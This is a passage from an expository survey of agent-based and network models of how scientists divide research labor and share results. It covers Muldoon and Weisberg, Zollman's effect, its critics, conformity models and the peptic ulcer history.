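To calculate her marginal contribution, a scientist has to know how many people already work on each project and what its success function is. Muldoon and Weisberg grant that Strevens's argument works if everyone knows both. They then built a simulation to find out what happens when people don't.

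In their simulation, 500 agents choose between two projects with the same maximum chance of success, one of which needs more workers to reach it. The agents sit at random places on a surface of 35 by 35 units whose opposite edges join, and distance represents how hard it is to communicate. Each agent counts the colleagues within its "radius of vision", works out its marginal contribution to each project, and joins the one that offers the greater reward under the Marge scheme. The agents choose in random order, and the simulation repeats this ten times so that the distribution can settle.

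At a radius of about 24 units, every agent sees all the others, and the agents divide as Strevens predicts, with a majority on the harder project. At 12 units or less, most work on the easier project. Below 7 units, none work on the harder one.

This happens because an agent that sees few colleagues underestimates how crowded the projects are. Muldoon and Weisberg use the success function K/(1 + exp(−rN)), where K is the maximum chance of success, N is the number of workers and r is how easy the project is. Suppose 250 agents work on each of two projects, and r is 0.02 for the harder one and 0.03 for the easier one. The easier project is then so close to its maximum that another worker would add about eight times as much to the harder project's chance of success. But an agent that sees only ten colleagues on each project calculates that it would add about one and a half times as much to the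 easier one's.

The agents could try to estimate the whole distribution from the colleagues they see. Muldoon and Weisberg doubt this would work for real scientists, who mostly talk to people with similar interests. Even an unbiased sample would give only proportions, and the calculation needs the actual number of people on each project, which few scientists could find out. The exact radius means little outside the simulation, since agents packed more densely need only a much smaller one.

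They also question whether anyone can know a success function. Scientists work on a new project only once, so its chance of success cannot be a frequency. It also doesn't seem to be a fact about the project, because a program built on phlogiston was never going to find the real principles of chemical reactivity. They conclude that these probabilities are best understood as the bets scientists are willing to make, which may differ from one scientist to another.

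To test this, they let each agent draw its own estimate of r from a bell curve centered on the true value, again 0.02 for one project and 0.03 for the other. When the curve had a standard deviation of 0.005, 1 percent of the agents ended up on the wrong project, and at 0.02, 7 percent did. That is a modest error given how much the estimates varied. At 0.02, about one agent in six would draw a value below zero for the harder project and so believe that extra workers reduce its chance of success. The error grew to nearly 12 percent when the projects differed more. In a community of only 50 agents, it was about 17 percent even at the smallest spread, and in that case too many agents chose the harder project.

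These figures give Strevens's defenders some support. Large communities can tolerate a good deal of disagreement about the odds, and the worst results come from not knowing where other people work. The simulation also doesn't test the priority rule directly. Its payoffs add up, so a second success counts in full, and Muldoon and Weisberg report no runs in which only the first success earns credit. They argue that the priority rule would make matters worse by sending still more scientists to a project that is already too crowded. That is plausible, but when a second success adds little, the best split also puts more scientists on the stronger project, so the size of the extra harm is unknown.

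Muldoon and Weisberg accept that scientists in a small, close-knit field, such as the one searching for the structure of DNA, may know what everyone is doing. In such a field, competition for credit could divide the labor about as well as Strevens claims. In other fields, somebody would have to check whether scientists know this, for example by asking them how many groups work on each approach and comparing their answers with a count.

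The priority rule may itself make it harder to find out what other scientists are working on. Heesen's *Communism and the Incentive to Share in Science* uses a game-theoretic model to argue that scientists who want credit will often share their results voluntarily. But a scientist choosing a project needs to know about others' projects before they have results, and someone who fears being beaten to a discovery has a good reason to keep her project secret.

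## Zollman's model of scientists who share results

Kevin Zollman argues in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007) that a community of scientists is sometimes more likely to reach the truth when its members see fewer of one another's results. Philosophers call this the Zollman effect. In Muldoon and Weisberg's model, by contrast, agents divided their labor badly when they could not see where their colleagues worked. Unlike Strevens's scientists, Zollman's do not compete for credit. Each works on whatever she thinks most likely to succeed, and they choose different work because their opinions differ.

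### Four researchers and two unlucky experiments

Four medical researchers, A, B, C and D, have an old treatment that they understand well and a new one that may be better or worse. Their probabilities that the new treatment is better are 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66. Each works on the treatment she thinks is better, so C and D test the new one, while A and B refine the old one. Work on the old treatment produces no evidence about the new one.

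The new treatment is better, but by chance both experiments come out slightly against it. Each result had a probability of 0.4 if the new treatment is better and 0.6 if it is worse. The two results together had a probability of 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 if it is better and 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 if it is worse. Before seeing them, D gave the new treatment a probability of 0.66 of being better. She multiplies 0.66 by 0.16 to get 0.1056, and 0.34 by 0.36 to get 0.1224. She then divides the first product by the sum of the two to get her new probability, 0.4632. The others calculate in the same way.

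| Researcher | At the start | After seeing both results | After seeing only her own |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.33 | 0.1796 | 0.33 |
| B | 0.49 | 0.2992 | 0.49 |
| C | 0.51 | 0.3163 | 0.410 |
| D | 0.66 | 0.4632 | 0.564 |

Once all four have shared their results, nobody thinks the new treatment is better, so nobody tests it again. Without further evidence to change their minds, the community permanently abandons the new treatment, even though it is better. The chance of two such unlucky results is 0.16.

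If D had seen only her own result, her credence would have been 0.564 (the paper prints 0.5621) and she would have run a second experiment. She would also continue if the four sat in a ring in the order A, C, B, D and each heard only from her two neighbors, because she would then hear nothing from C. A and B would still see D's results. If her favorable results came to outnumber her unfavorable ones by three, B's credence would rise above one half and B would join her.

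Zollman's story stops after one round, but one can continue it by assuming that every later experiment is as informative as the first. If the four share all their results, they all have the same running tally. D, the most hopeful, gives up when unfavorable results outnumber favorable ones by two. Since the better treatment produces a favorable result 60 percent of the time, the chance that this ever happens is (0.4/0.6)², or about 0.44. The chance would be the same if D worked alone, so having three colleagues does not make the better treatment any less likely to be abandoned.

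If C and D worked without seeing each other's results, everyone would abandon the treatment only if both of them gave up. C gives up after a single net unfavorable result, which has a chance of 0.67, so the chance that both do is 0.67 × 0.44, or 0.30. But if all four worked in complete isolation, A and B would never learn that the treatment works. A sparse network that still links everybody can provide some of both advantages.

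### Beliefs, choices and payoffs

Zollman took his model from economics. Bala and Goyal's *Learning from Neighbors* (1996; final version 1998) studies people who repeatedly choose between actions whose payoffs they do not know. In the simplest case there are two actions, an old one that succeeds half the time and a new one whose success rate depends on the state of the world. The new action succeeds with probability π, which is above one half, in the good state and with probability 1 − π in the bad state. This is a version of the two-armed bandit problem from statistics, in which a gambler faces two slot machines and learns about a machine only when somebody plays it.

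Every agent starts with a probability that the world is in the good state. In each round she chooses the new action if that probability is above one half and the old action if it is below. She then receives a random payoff, observes the choices and payoffs of the agents she is linked to, and updates her probability on all these results by Bayes's rule. With π = 0.6, each success of the new action multiplies the odds on the good state by 1.5, and each failure divides them by 1.5. The four researchers' experiments have the same strength.

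These agents are simpler than fully rational ones in two ways. They consider only the next payoff, so they never try an action they think is worse in order to learn about it. They also learn nothing from which actions their neighbors choose. In the ring, for example, A does not infer that D must have some reason to persist with a treatment that had just failed twice. Bala and Goyal adopt both simplifications to keep the mathematics manageable and to isolate the effect of the network.

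They then place infinitely many agents on a line, each observing the agent on either side, and add a "Royal Family" of five agents whom everybody observes. Suppose π is 0.6 and every agent starts with a probability between 0.50 and 0.69 that the new action is better, so that all of them try it. The chance that all five royals fail in the first round is 0.4⁵, or about 1 percent. If they do, everybody sees those five failures and at most three successes, from herself and her two neighbors. Seeing two more failures than successes is enough to push every agent's probability below one half, so the entire society moves to the old action and stays there. The new action was better, and 60 percent of the agents succeeded with it, but each agent saw at most eight results.

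Without the Royal Family, the same society settles on the better action with probability 1. Agents whose neighborhoods do not overlap see separate evidence, so each has an independent chance of sticking with the new action forever. Among infinitely many such agents, at least one will. Bala and Goyal prove that everybody in a connected society, where a chain of neighbors links any two people, ends up with the same long-run payoff, so the others eventually adopt the new action too.

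### The cycle, the wheel and the complete network

Everyone in a finite society can be wrong through bad luck, whereas everyone in an infinite society can be wrong only if something like a Royal Family correlates its members' errors. Zollman wanted to know whether the number of links still matters in small communities, and whether the Royal Family causes trouble because of its central position or simply because it adds links.

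Zollman compared the ring-shaped cycle and the complete network with a wheel, which is a cycle in which one agent is also linked to everyone else. In his simulations the new method was better, and each agent started with a random probability between 0 and 1 that this was so. The agents then repeatedly chose a method, observed results and updated their probabilities. A run ended in failure when every agent was using the old method, because no new information could then arrive. It ended in success when every agent's probability that the new method was better exceeded 0.9999.

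Across 10,000 runs at each size, the cycle succeeded most often, followed by the wheel and then the complete network. Zollman warns against taking the success rates themselves seriously, since they depend on the assumed payoffs. He reports that the order of the three networks stayed the same whenever he changed the payoffs or the number of methods, although *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017) later identified settings at which the effect vanishes. When the complete network succeeded, it was much faster than the other two. It also got faster as it grew, while the cycle and the wheel got slower.

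Three networks are a small sample, so Zollman then tested every possible network of three to six agents, again with 10,000 runs each. Among the networks of six, the best predictor of success was density, the share of possible links that exist. A cycle of six has 6 of the 15 possible links, a density of 0.4, while a complete network has a density of 1. Denser networks succeeded less often. The only other common measure that improved the prediction was the extent to which an agent's neighbors are linked to one another, and networks with more of these links also succeeded less often. How unequally the links were distributed had no correlation with success. The wheel's weakness therefore seems to come from its extra links and not from having a center.

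Four of the five most reliable six-scientist networks had so few links that removing any one link would have split the community in two. The five fastest had every possible link or lacked at most three. Across all networks of six, success rates ranged from roughly 80 to 90 percent, while the average time to success ranged from about 200 rounds to about 1,400. Among the most reliable networks, a small gain in reliability could therefore add hundreds of rounds.

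All these runs assume that the new method is better. If it is worse, the community always ends up with the old one, and the network affects only how long that takes. If one new method in ten is an improvement, a sparse network that raises the success rate from 80 to 90 percent leads the community to adopt one more good method in every hundred. The sparse community will also be slower to drop the nine in ten that are worse. Zollman makes no general recommendation. He would prefer more isolated scientists where accuracy matters most, and more connected ones where speed matters or first impressions are probably right.

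### How bad luck spreads

The effect requires a run of bad results to reach so many agents that they abandon the new method at once, and the last agent using it must then give it up too. Zollman compared the complete network of six agents with the most reliable network of that size. After a disappointing round, about four times as many agents switched methods in the complete network. When only one agent was still using the new method, the complete network was almost three times as likely to have nobody using it in the next round. The last supporter in the complete network had seen everyone's bad results and was wavering, while the last supporter in a sparse network had seen only a few of them.

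Second, the trap requires that an abandoned option stop producing evidence. If the four researchers received data on the new treatment whichever treatment they worked on, as the agents in Hallgren's phlogiston simulation do, further results would correct the unlucky early results, and more sharing would speed up learning. The trap would also disappear if work on the old treatment revealed something about the new one.

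Dense networks are fast because good and bad results spread through them equally quickly. In this version of the model, however, only undue pessimism about a new method can become permanent. If lucky results lead everyone to adopt a new method that is worse, everyone keeps testing it and discovers the mistake. If unlucky results lead everyone to drop a better one, nobody tests it again, so the mistake goes undiscovered.

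A planner could easily fix this by letting the four researchers share everything and paying one of them to test the new treatment for another ten rounds. A researcher running a controlled trial with equal numbers of patients on each treatment would also keep learning about both. So the harm depends on all the researchers acting on their current opinions. Zollman gives two reasons to expect this of scientists: present success helps their careers, and each would rather leave the extra testing to somebody else, since she can learn from the results without doing the work.

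Kitcher's solution was to reward some scientists for working on a theory they think is wrong. Zollman finds this awkward because it requires scientists to act against their own best judgment, while his researchers always follow theirs. But Zollman's solution works only if the researchers disagree at the start. If all four had started at 0.49, none of them would ever have tried the new treatment, whatever the network. Communicating less would therefore not help Kitcher's hundred chemists of 1787, whose estimates agree to two decimal places.

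### Two uncertain methods and stubborn scientists

The old method in the first version is a known quantity. Scientists often know little about either of their options, and in 2010 Zollman published a version in which they have to learn about both. Each scientist's opinion about a method is now a beta distribution, a curve over all the success rates the method might have. Two numbers, α and β, fix its shape. One can think of them as successes and failures that the scientist imagines having already seen. *Communication and Diversity* (2014), a set of lecture slides on this version, gives the updating rule. The scientist initially expects a success rate of α/(α + β), and after n trials with s successes she expects

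(α + s) / (α + β + n)

In each round, each scientist makes 1,000 attempts with the method she expects to do better. One method succeeds with probability 0.5 and the other with 0.499. The success rate in a single round typically differs from its true value by about 0.016, or 16 times the gap between the methods. A scientist who tried both would need roughly 2,000 rounds on each before the expected gap reached twice its standard error.

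Early results can therefore easily mislead. Suppose that, after a few poor rounds, a scientist expects a success rate of 0.490 from the better method. She switches to the worse one, learns that its success rate is about 0.499, and has no reason to go back. Her estimate of the worse method is accurate, but she still underestimates the better one, which she no longer tries.

Zollman drew α and β at random from between 0 and 4, ran the simulation for 10,000 rounds, and counted a run as successful if every scientist was using the better method at the end. The cycle again did better than the wheel, and the wheel better than the complete network. Among all networks of up to six scientists, denser ones did worse on average.

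He then made the scientists more stubborn. Larger values of α and β make new evidence change a scientist's beliefs less. If both are 2, a lucky round with 530 successes raises her expectation from 0.5 to 0.530. If both are 3,500, the same round raises it only to 0.504, because her initial beliefs carry as much weight as 7,000 earlier trials.

Zollman raised the upper limit for α and β in networks of seven. Up to about 1,000, the results resembled the earlier ones. At about 3,000, the three networks performed almost equally, slightly below the best results at either extreme. At 7,000, the order had reversed, and the complete network was by far the best. Stubborn scientists do not drop a method after a few bad rounds, so sharing everything no longer leads them to agree too soon, and they need a lot of evidence to overcome their initial opinions. Each scientist sees seven experiments a round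 in the complete network but only three in the cycle. In many of the sparse networks, scientists still disagreed when the simulation ended.

A community that still disagrees after 10,000 rounds might agree later, so whether it counts as a failure depends on the cutoff. Zollman replies that 10,000 rounds is already extreme, and that a community that needed longer would be of little use to patients. Stubbornness helps only if the scientists favor different methods. If all seven were firmly convinced that the worse method was better, none would test the other.

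Zollman argues that a community needs transient diversity, a variety of approaches that lasts long enough to test them and then gives way to agreement. Either sparse links between scientists or strong initial opinions can provide it, but the two together make the variety last too long. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* extends the idea to cooperative teams in general, and argues that many of the known ways to improve a team's solutions work by keeping different solutions in play while the team moves toward consensus. Kitcher's and Strevens's models cannot show the harm of too much variety, because in them everyone recognizes a success as soon as it happens.

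Zollman's scientists look worse individually when they miss available evidence or cling to their opinions, yet their community does better. *Communication and Diversity* suggests that this conflict comes partly from using two standards. Each scientist counts as rational if she chooses the method with the highest expected payoff, while the community counts as successful if it reliably ends up with the better method. A lone scientist of this type is not very good by the second standard either. D, working alone, would abandon the better treatment 44 percent of the time. According to the slides, though, individual and group rationality can still conflict when both are judged by reliability.

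Another objection in the slides is that the model assumes a method's success rate never changes. A new technique usually improves as people learn to use it, then yields less once the easy applications are gone. Zollman acknowledges this limitation. If methods improve with practice, dropping one early is worse than his figures suggest, because its first results are poorer than those it could later produce.

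### The peptic ulcer case

Zollman's historical example for the 2010 version is research on peptic ulcers, sores in the lining of the stomach or upper intestine. From the late nineteenth century, some researchers suspected that bacteria caused ulcers, and others blamed stomach acid. In 1954 the gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer reported that he had examined tissue from more than 1,000 people and found no bacteria living in the stomach. According to Zollman, researchers found the study convincing and largely gave up on the bacterial explanation. The Greek doctor John Lykoudis treated ulcer patients with antibiotics from 1958 on, apparently with success, but he could not publish his results, and the authorities eventually fined him.

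Palmer had used a stain that does not show *Helicobacter pylori* well. Robin Warren saw the bacterium in 1979 with a different stain, and Barry Marshall later drank a solution containing it, fell ill and cured himself with antibiotics. The two received a Nobel Prize in 2005 for showing that it is the main cause of peptic ulcers. Zollman suggests that doctors might have learned this sooner if fewer people had read Palmer's study, or if some had been too committed to the bacterial theory to believe it. If both had happened, he adds, the dispute might still be going on.

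Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease and its relevance for network epistemology*, checked whether there was much bacterial research for Palmer to end. They searched a medical database for English-language papers on the causes of peptic ulcer from 1943 to 1953 and analyzed 162 of them. Only four mentioned bacteria as a possible cause, and only one of those discussed the idea in any detail, while 145 contained "acid" or a related term. The sample leaves out work in other languages, and automatic indexing may have missed some papers, but the results are still strong evidence that most English-speaking specialists had lost interest in bacteria before Palmer published.

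Researchers had other reasons to lose interest in the bacterial theory of ulcers. Edward Rosenow had blamed streptococci from infected teeth and tonsils, but other researchers could not reproduce his results. Surgeons could relieve ulcers by cutting the nerve that controls acid secretion. During the Second World War, ulcers became common among soldiers, which drew attention to stress as a possible cause. Many researchers also thought that ulcers had several causes, so they were not choosing between two rival theories as Zollman's scientists are.

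Palmer's mistake also differed from the one in the model. Chance results mislead Zollman's researchers, and more experiments of the same sort would eventually correct the error. Palmer's stain would have kept missing the bacteria however often people repeated his study. Correcting his mistake required a change of method, and wide circulation could help with that by giving more readers the chance to spot the flaw. Other researchers had already warned about the stain in a paper that Palmer cited.

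Radomski and colleagues doubt that a replacement example will be easy to find. In such a case, a community would have to work on the better theory and then abandon it mainly because misleading results had spread widely, not because of dogmatism or bias. Rejected theories usually keep some defenders, so the result is controversy. Radomski and colleagues still think the model is useful for exploring what could happen, but without a documented case, it gives no evidence that scientists have ever been harmed by sharing their results too widely.

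## When sharing results does no harm

Zollman reported that sparse networks kept their advantage over dense ones whatever the payoffs. Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor tested that claim in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* and found that it does not hold. In most of the settings they tried, the cycle was no more reliable than the complete network, and it was always slower.

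They reran Zollman's 2007 model on cycles and complete networks of 4 to 100 scientists. They kept the old method's success rate at one half, but varied the better method's from 0.501 to 0.7 and the number of trials each scientist made per round from 1 to several thousand. They ran each setting at least 10,000 times. A smaller set of runs with Zollman's 2010 version, in which scientists have to learn about both methods, gave similar results. They measured the Zollman effect as the cycle's success rate minus the complete network's.

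### Close options, small groups and little data

Zollman had set the better method's success rate at 0.501. With 10 scientists and 1,000 trials each per round, the effect shrank as that rate rose, to less than two percentage points at 0.51 and to zero from 0.525 upward.

The reason is that misleading results become rare. Results mislead a community when the better method happens to succeed in fewer than half of its trials. The table gives the chance of this in a single round, for one scientist and for five who pool their results. (With random starting opinions, about five of the ten would begin on the new method.)

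| Success rate of the better method | One scientist, 1,000 trials | Five scientists, 5,000 trials |
|---|---|---|
| 0.501 | 47% | 44% |
| 0.51 | 26% | 8% |
| 0.525 | 6% | 0.02% |

When the better method has a 0.501 chance of success, even a round's pooled results are close to a coin toss, so a community that shares them can easily be misled as a whole. If the chance is 0.525, pooled results are almost never misleading, and scientists gain no protection by hiding their results from one another.

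Sharing results also does less harm in larger communities. With 100 scientists and a better method that succeeds 50.1 percent of the time, the complete network reached the right answer in 99.12 percent of runs and the cycle in 100 percent. The cycle therefore gained about one extra correct outcome per 114 runs, but it took 1,977 rounds on average, compared with 20 for the complete network.

A short calculation explains the figure of 99 percent. As with the four medical researchers, a community that shares everything abandons the better method only if its most hopeful member does. Suppose she initially believes with probability c that the new method is better. For her to give up, the evidence has to favor the wrong answer by odds of c to 1 − c. If evidence arrives in small steps, the chance that a better method ever produces evidence this misleading is (1 − c)/c. That is 11 percent if she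 starts at 0.9 and 1 percent if she starts at 0.99.

A larger community is likely to include a more hopeful member, and it is more reliable mostly because that person is very hard to discourage. When starting probabilities are random between 0 and 1, a complete network of N scientists fails with an average probability of about 1/(N − 1). This gives 1.0 percent for 100 scientists, compared with 0.88 percent in the simulations, and 20 percent for six, which agrees with the least reliable of Zollman's six-scientist networks.

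The amount of data per round also matters, because the formula assumes small steps. Rosenstock and colleagues kept 10 scientists and a success rate of 0.51 and varied the trials per round from 10 to 10,000. The effect was larger with fewer trials. They point out that a community needs about the same total amount of data to settle, however the data are divided. In a cycle, a scientist who needs 1,200 results gets them in 20 rounds if everyone makes 20 trials per round, and in 4 rounds (the paper prints 12) if everyone makes 100. The scientist therefore has 20 occasions to give up in the first case and 4 in the second. With large batches, a run of bad luck that would have been discouraging partway through may reverse before the scientist sees the results.

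The Zollman effect therefore occurs only when the options are nearly equal in merit, the community is small and each round yields little data. Rosenstock and colleagues also found that the effect is stronger where communities take longer to settle. They think this is counterintuitive as advice, because scientists following it would share less when good data are hardest to get.

### What the criticism refutes

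Rosenstock and colleagues refute the claim that sparse networks have an advantage at every setting. They never saw the complete network do better than the cycle in Zollman's own model, so the cycle may still have an advantage too small for 10,000 runs to detect. But such a small advantage would not justify making a community a hundred times slower.

These results do not show that the effect is rare in science. Most of the settings tried showed no effect, but that proportion depends on where the modeler stops. If the success rates had stopped at 0.51 instead of 0.7, the effect would have looked common. Open questions in science may also be harder than average, because scientists settle the easy ones quickly. The paper says that nobody knows which real communities the settings describe, and concludes only that confidence in the effect should fall "to some degree". A February 2016 draft more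 bluntly called cutting connections "a robustly poor recommendation".

The model's communities choose the worse treatment most often when the two treatments are nearly equal, which is also when the mistake does the least harm to patients. If the old treatment succeeds 50 percent of the time and the new one 50.1 percent, a community that wrongly stays with the old one successfully treats about one fewer patient in every thousand. For a scientist who wants the true answer for its own sake, though, the mistake is just as bad however small the difference.

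Sharing results does more harm when the options differ a lot but data are scarce, as with a rare disease. Chance variation in a success rate shrinks with the square root of the number of trials, so a gap of 0.1 with 10 patients per doctor is about as hard to see as a gap of 0.01 with 1,000. By that reasoning, the Zollman effect would be about the same size, under two points, for ten doctors who each see ten patients per round. But choosing the worse treatment would mean one more failure for every ten patients instead of every hundred. With four doctors instead of ten, the risk of abandoning the better treatment would be higher.

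The critics accept that a community has to keep testing its options for long enough. Rosenstock and colleagues say this holds in all the models they discuss, but they object to limiting communication as a way to achieve it. Zollman's position is now close to theirs. In *Beliefs and Social Networks*, Zollman (2025) cites their paper and accepts that variety matters little on easy problems, which individuals are likely to solve on their own. He still thinks variety helps on hard problems, and says that whether it is worth the delay depends on the problem.

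### Scientists who sometimes try the other option

In Zollman's original model, scientists never test a method they think is worse. Kummerfeld and Zollman (2016), in *Conservatism and the Scientific State of Nature*, simulated scientists who sometimes do. Each of eight scientists chooses between two options. With probability 1 − ε she picks the one with the higher average payoff in the results she has seen, and with probability ε she tries the other. The worse option always yields 0. The better one yields a random amount with mean 1 and standard deviation 9, so a single attempt yields less than 0 about 46 percent of the time. Kummerfeld and Zollman judged a community by its average payoff over the whole run, not by whether it ended in the right consensus.

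The cycle earned more than the complete network when ε was low, as in the earlier models, but less when ε was high. Suppose all eight scientists have come to prefer the worse option. If ε is 0.05, at least one of them will still try the better one in about a third of rounds, so bad luck can delay a return to the better option but cannot permanently prevent one. If ε is 0.35, at least one of them tries it in 97 percent of rounds. The community then has all the variety it needs, and sharing lets more scientists learn from each attempt, since all eight see the result in the complete network and only three do in a cycle.

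Rosenstock and colleagues also reran this model with ε at 0.05 and 0.35. They raised the better option's average payoff from 1 to as much as 4 and tried a standard deviation of 3. The cycle's advantage at low ε and the complete network's advantage at high ε both shrank as the better option became easier to recognize. Each scientist made 50 attempts per round, and the average of those attempts falls below 0 about 22 percent of the time with Kummerfeld and Zollman's payoffs, but almost never with an average payoff of 4 and a standard deviation of 3. Rosenstock and colleagues ran only 100 simulations per setting, so this is weaker evidence than their test of the original model.

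Exploring lowers a community's payoff once it knows which option is better. If ε stays at 0.35, the community still devotes 35 percent of its effort to the worse option and can earn at most 65 percent of the best possible payoff. If ε is 0.05, it can earn up to 95 percent. A sensible community would therefore explore a lot at first and less as evidence accumulates.

It is also doubtful that scientists would explore enough on their own. Zollman now calls exploration a kind of public good, which each scientist would rather leave others to provide. Suppose that trying the less promising option lowers a scientist's expected payoff by 10 units, and the information is worth 2 units to each person who sees it. In a complete network of eight, the attempt is worth 16 units to the group but only 2 to the scientist who makes it, so she doesn't try. In a cycle, only she and her two neighbors see the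 result at first, so it is initially worth 6 units, and even a generous scientist would have less reason to try. Kummerfeld and Zollman conclude that science is not always most efficient when institutions leave scientists alone, and that in some situations encouraging unpopular, risky work would help.

### Arguments, biased colleagues and conformity

Rosenstock and colleagues mostly changed the parameter values in Zollman's model. In *Robustness and Idealizations in Agent-Based Models of Scientific Interaction*, Frey and Šešelja (2018) instead changed the structure of Zollman's 2010 version. They altered how it represents the success of rival theories, how scientists interact, and how they assess which theory to work on. They concluded that the effect of connectedness on a community's efficiency is "a highly context-dependent matter".

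What scientists share varies with context. The scientists in Zollman's model share only counts of successes and failures, while real ones also tell one another what is wrong with a result. *Epistemic Effects of Scientific Interaction* (Borg, Frey and colleagues, 2018) studies communication with a model in which agents exchange arguments. It uses the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung's idea of representing arguments as claims that attack other claims. In the ulcer case, Palmer's failure to find bacteria attacks the bacterial theory. The warning that his stain could miss bacteria attacks Palmer's result, and so defends the theory.

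This removes part of Zollman's trap. An argument can restore an abandoned theory's reputation without a new trial if it reaches the people who gave the theory up. Zollman summarizes Borg and colleagues as finding that whether communication helps depends on how agents share information and whether they are willing to pass on arguments against their current position. This fits the example, in which wide communication would have done harm if Palmer's followers had reported only his finding, and would have helped if they had also reported the stain.

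Another change is to let some scientists have an agenda. In 2015, Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner modeled agents who try to bring the community around to their view, and Rosenstock and colleagues report that better connected networks did better against them. A simple calculation suggests why. Suppose that a new treatment is better than the old one, that honest tests of it come out favorable 60 percent of the time, and that one biased scientist reports an unfavorable result every round. In a cycle, his neighbor sees his result and two honest ones, including her own. On average, the honest results put her 0.4 favorable results ahead and his puts her 0.6 behind, so if she trusts him she moves steadily toward the wrong answer. In a complete network of ten, the nine honest results put everyone 1.8 ahead on average, and they are still 0.8 ahead after his report. More connections therefore dilute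 the bias, as long as most scientists are honest and are testing the new treatment.

Connections between scientists can also carry social pressure. Weatherall and O'Connor illustrate this in *Conformity in Scientific Networks* with the case of Ignaz Semmelweis, a physician in Vienna. In 1846, about 10 percent of patients in the clinic where he worked died of childbed fever, compared with 3 to 4 percent in the clinic next door. The next year he made student doctors wash their hands and the death rate fell sharply, but his peers rejected the practice. Weatherall and O'Connor suspect they did so partly because they wanted to act like their colleagues, though they admit that nobody can know.

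In their model a scientist wants to succeed and also to act as her neighbors do. If a of her neighbors used method A in the last round and b used method B, she values A at

k(a − b) + (the success rate she expects from A)

and she values B in the same way with a and b reversed. The number k measures how much she cares about conforming. She therefore uses a better but unpopular method only if its expected advantage is larger than 2k times the difference between the number of neighbors on each side.

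Weatherall and O'Connor put the chance of survival at 0.90 without handwashing and 0.97 with it. Suppose k = 0.01 and a doctor knows both figures. If she has three neighbors and none of them wash their hands, the pressure against washing is 0.06, which is less than the advantage of 0.07, so she washes. With four such neighbors the pressure is 0.08 and she does not, although she knows that washing saves lives. Better connected doctors conform more in this example because the pressure depends on the number of neighbors who don't wash. When Weatherall and O'Connor used the proportion of neighbors instead, their results were essentially the same once they rescaled k.

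They report that conformity generally makes a community less likely to reach an accurate consensus, and that it can divide a community permanently. One of the networks they consider consists of two tightly connected groups with a single link between them. Suppose each group has six doctors, only the first group washes its hands, and k is again 0.01. The doctor in the second group who is linked to the first has five neighbors who don't wash and one who does. The pressure on her to conform is 0.08, so she still doesn't wash her hands even after her contact's results have convinced her that it works. Her five colleagues see no results from handwashing, so they have no reason to change their minds.

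Conformity can help in other circumstances. Zollman found in a different model that scientists who adopt the majority opinion of their neighbors often end up better informed. Each scientist in that model starts with private evidence that is more likely to be right than wrong, so following the majority pools that evidence. If five people are each independently right 60 percent of the time, their majority is right 68 percent of the time. Weatherall and O'Connor's agents do not start with good evidence, and they can share data directly, so they gain little by copying one another. The harm in this model comes from how scientists respond to one another's choices, and the scientists could avoid it while still sharing every result.

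### Keeping both options open without silence

Rosenstock and colleagues propose three remedies for early convergence that let scientists see all the data: demanding more data before reaching a verdict, exploring deliberately, and having some stubborn scientists. All three keep the less popular method in use for longer, but they differ in who bears the burden of this and in what happens when that method really is worse.

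A community could agree not to abandon a method until it has a certain amount of data, which Rosenstock and colleagues compare to the standards that social scientists are adopting after failures to replicate. Suppose the new method succeeds 51 percent of the time and the scientists want at most a 5 percent chance that the results point the wrong way. They need about 6,800 trials, which ten scientists making 1,000 trials each can complete in one round. If the new method succeeds 50.1 percent of the time, they need about 676,000 trials, or 68 rounds, compared with the 1,977 rounds that the cycle of 100 scientists needed at the same success rate. But the community has to choose the number of trials before it knows how much the methods' success rates differ. A rule designed for a small difference would require unnecessary trials when the difference was large, unless it let scientists stop early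 once the difference was obvious.

Deliberate exploration diverts less effort from the more promising option, because only a small part of the community's effort has to go to the less promising one. Ten laboratories could each spend a tenth of their time on it, or one could work on it full time, and both arrangements would produce the same amount of data. Using one laboratory makes more sense where switching methods requires new equipment or training, but that laboratory is less likely to discover anything, and somebody would have to compensate it.

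A funding agency could organize this, but its reviewers may all prefer the same approach. To avoid funding only that approach, the agency could use a weighted lottery, in which better-rated proposals have a better chance but none is certain to win. Suppose reviewers rate one approach at 6 and its rival at 4, and there are ten grants. If the agency funds the top-rated proposals, all ten may go to the first approach. If it draws each grant at random in proportion to the ratings, the rival gets four on average, and the chance that it gets none is about 0.6 percent. The agency doesn't need to know which unpopular idea deserves support, but it must accept that some of the money will go to ideas its reviewers think are worse. Where quick agreement matters more than accuracy, the lottery may be a bad choice.

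A few stubborn scientists can keep a community from wrongly abandoning a better method, without any organization. By the calculation for complete networks, one scientist who starts with probability 0.99 that the new method is better reduces the chance of this mistake to about 1 percent, however few colleagues she has. If she is wrong, with success rates of 0.501 and 0.499 and 1,000 trials per round, she would need about 570 rounds on her own to change her mind, while a colleague who started at 0.6 would need about 50. But only she wastes her time, and the others can use the better method and see her results. Making everybody stubborn wastes much more time, and in Zollman's 2010 simulations it left many sparse communities still divided after 10,000 rounds.

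*Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* adds transmission errors to the mechanisms that can maintain diversity in a group, and Zollman adds confirmation bias and the habit of ignoring some groups of colleagues. These mechanisms may explain why real communities are more diverse than an ideally rational one would be, but nobody would recommend that scientists reason badly or disregard their colleagues. Zollman also warns that some of these mechanisms are particularly likely to polarize a community, which keeps it from reaching agreement.

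Withholding results can still be useful if it is temporary. When the astronomers of the Event Horizon Telescope made the first image of a black hole, four teams worked on the data in isolation and compared their images only at the end. This was meant to stop one team's mistakes from influencing the others, not to keep rival theories alive. The delay was short, and everyone knew when it would end.

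In medicine, research ethics limits deliberate exploration. Doctors may normally enroll patients in a trial only if there is real uncertainty about which treatment is better, so a funder cannot pay a doctor to prescribe a drug she believes is inferior. But if doctors disagree, each can prescribe the treatment she thinks best, and the community learns about both until the shared results persuade the last holdout.

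## Weisberg and Muldoon's landscape of research approaches

The doctors in Zollman's model choose between two known treatments. Scientists often face a less clearly defined choice, because there are thousands of slightly different ways to study a topic and nobody knows in advance which will produce useful results. Weisberg and Muldoon's *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (2009) models this situation as a search across a map.

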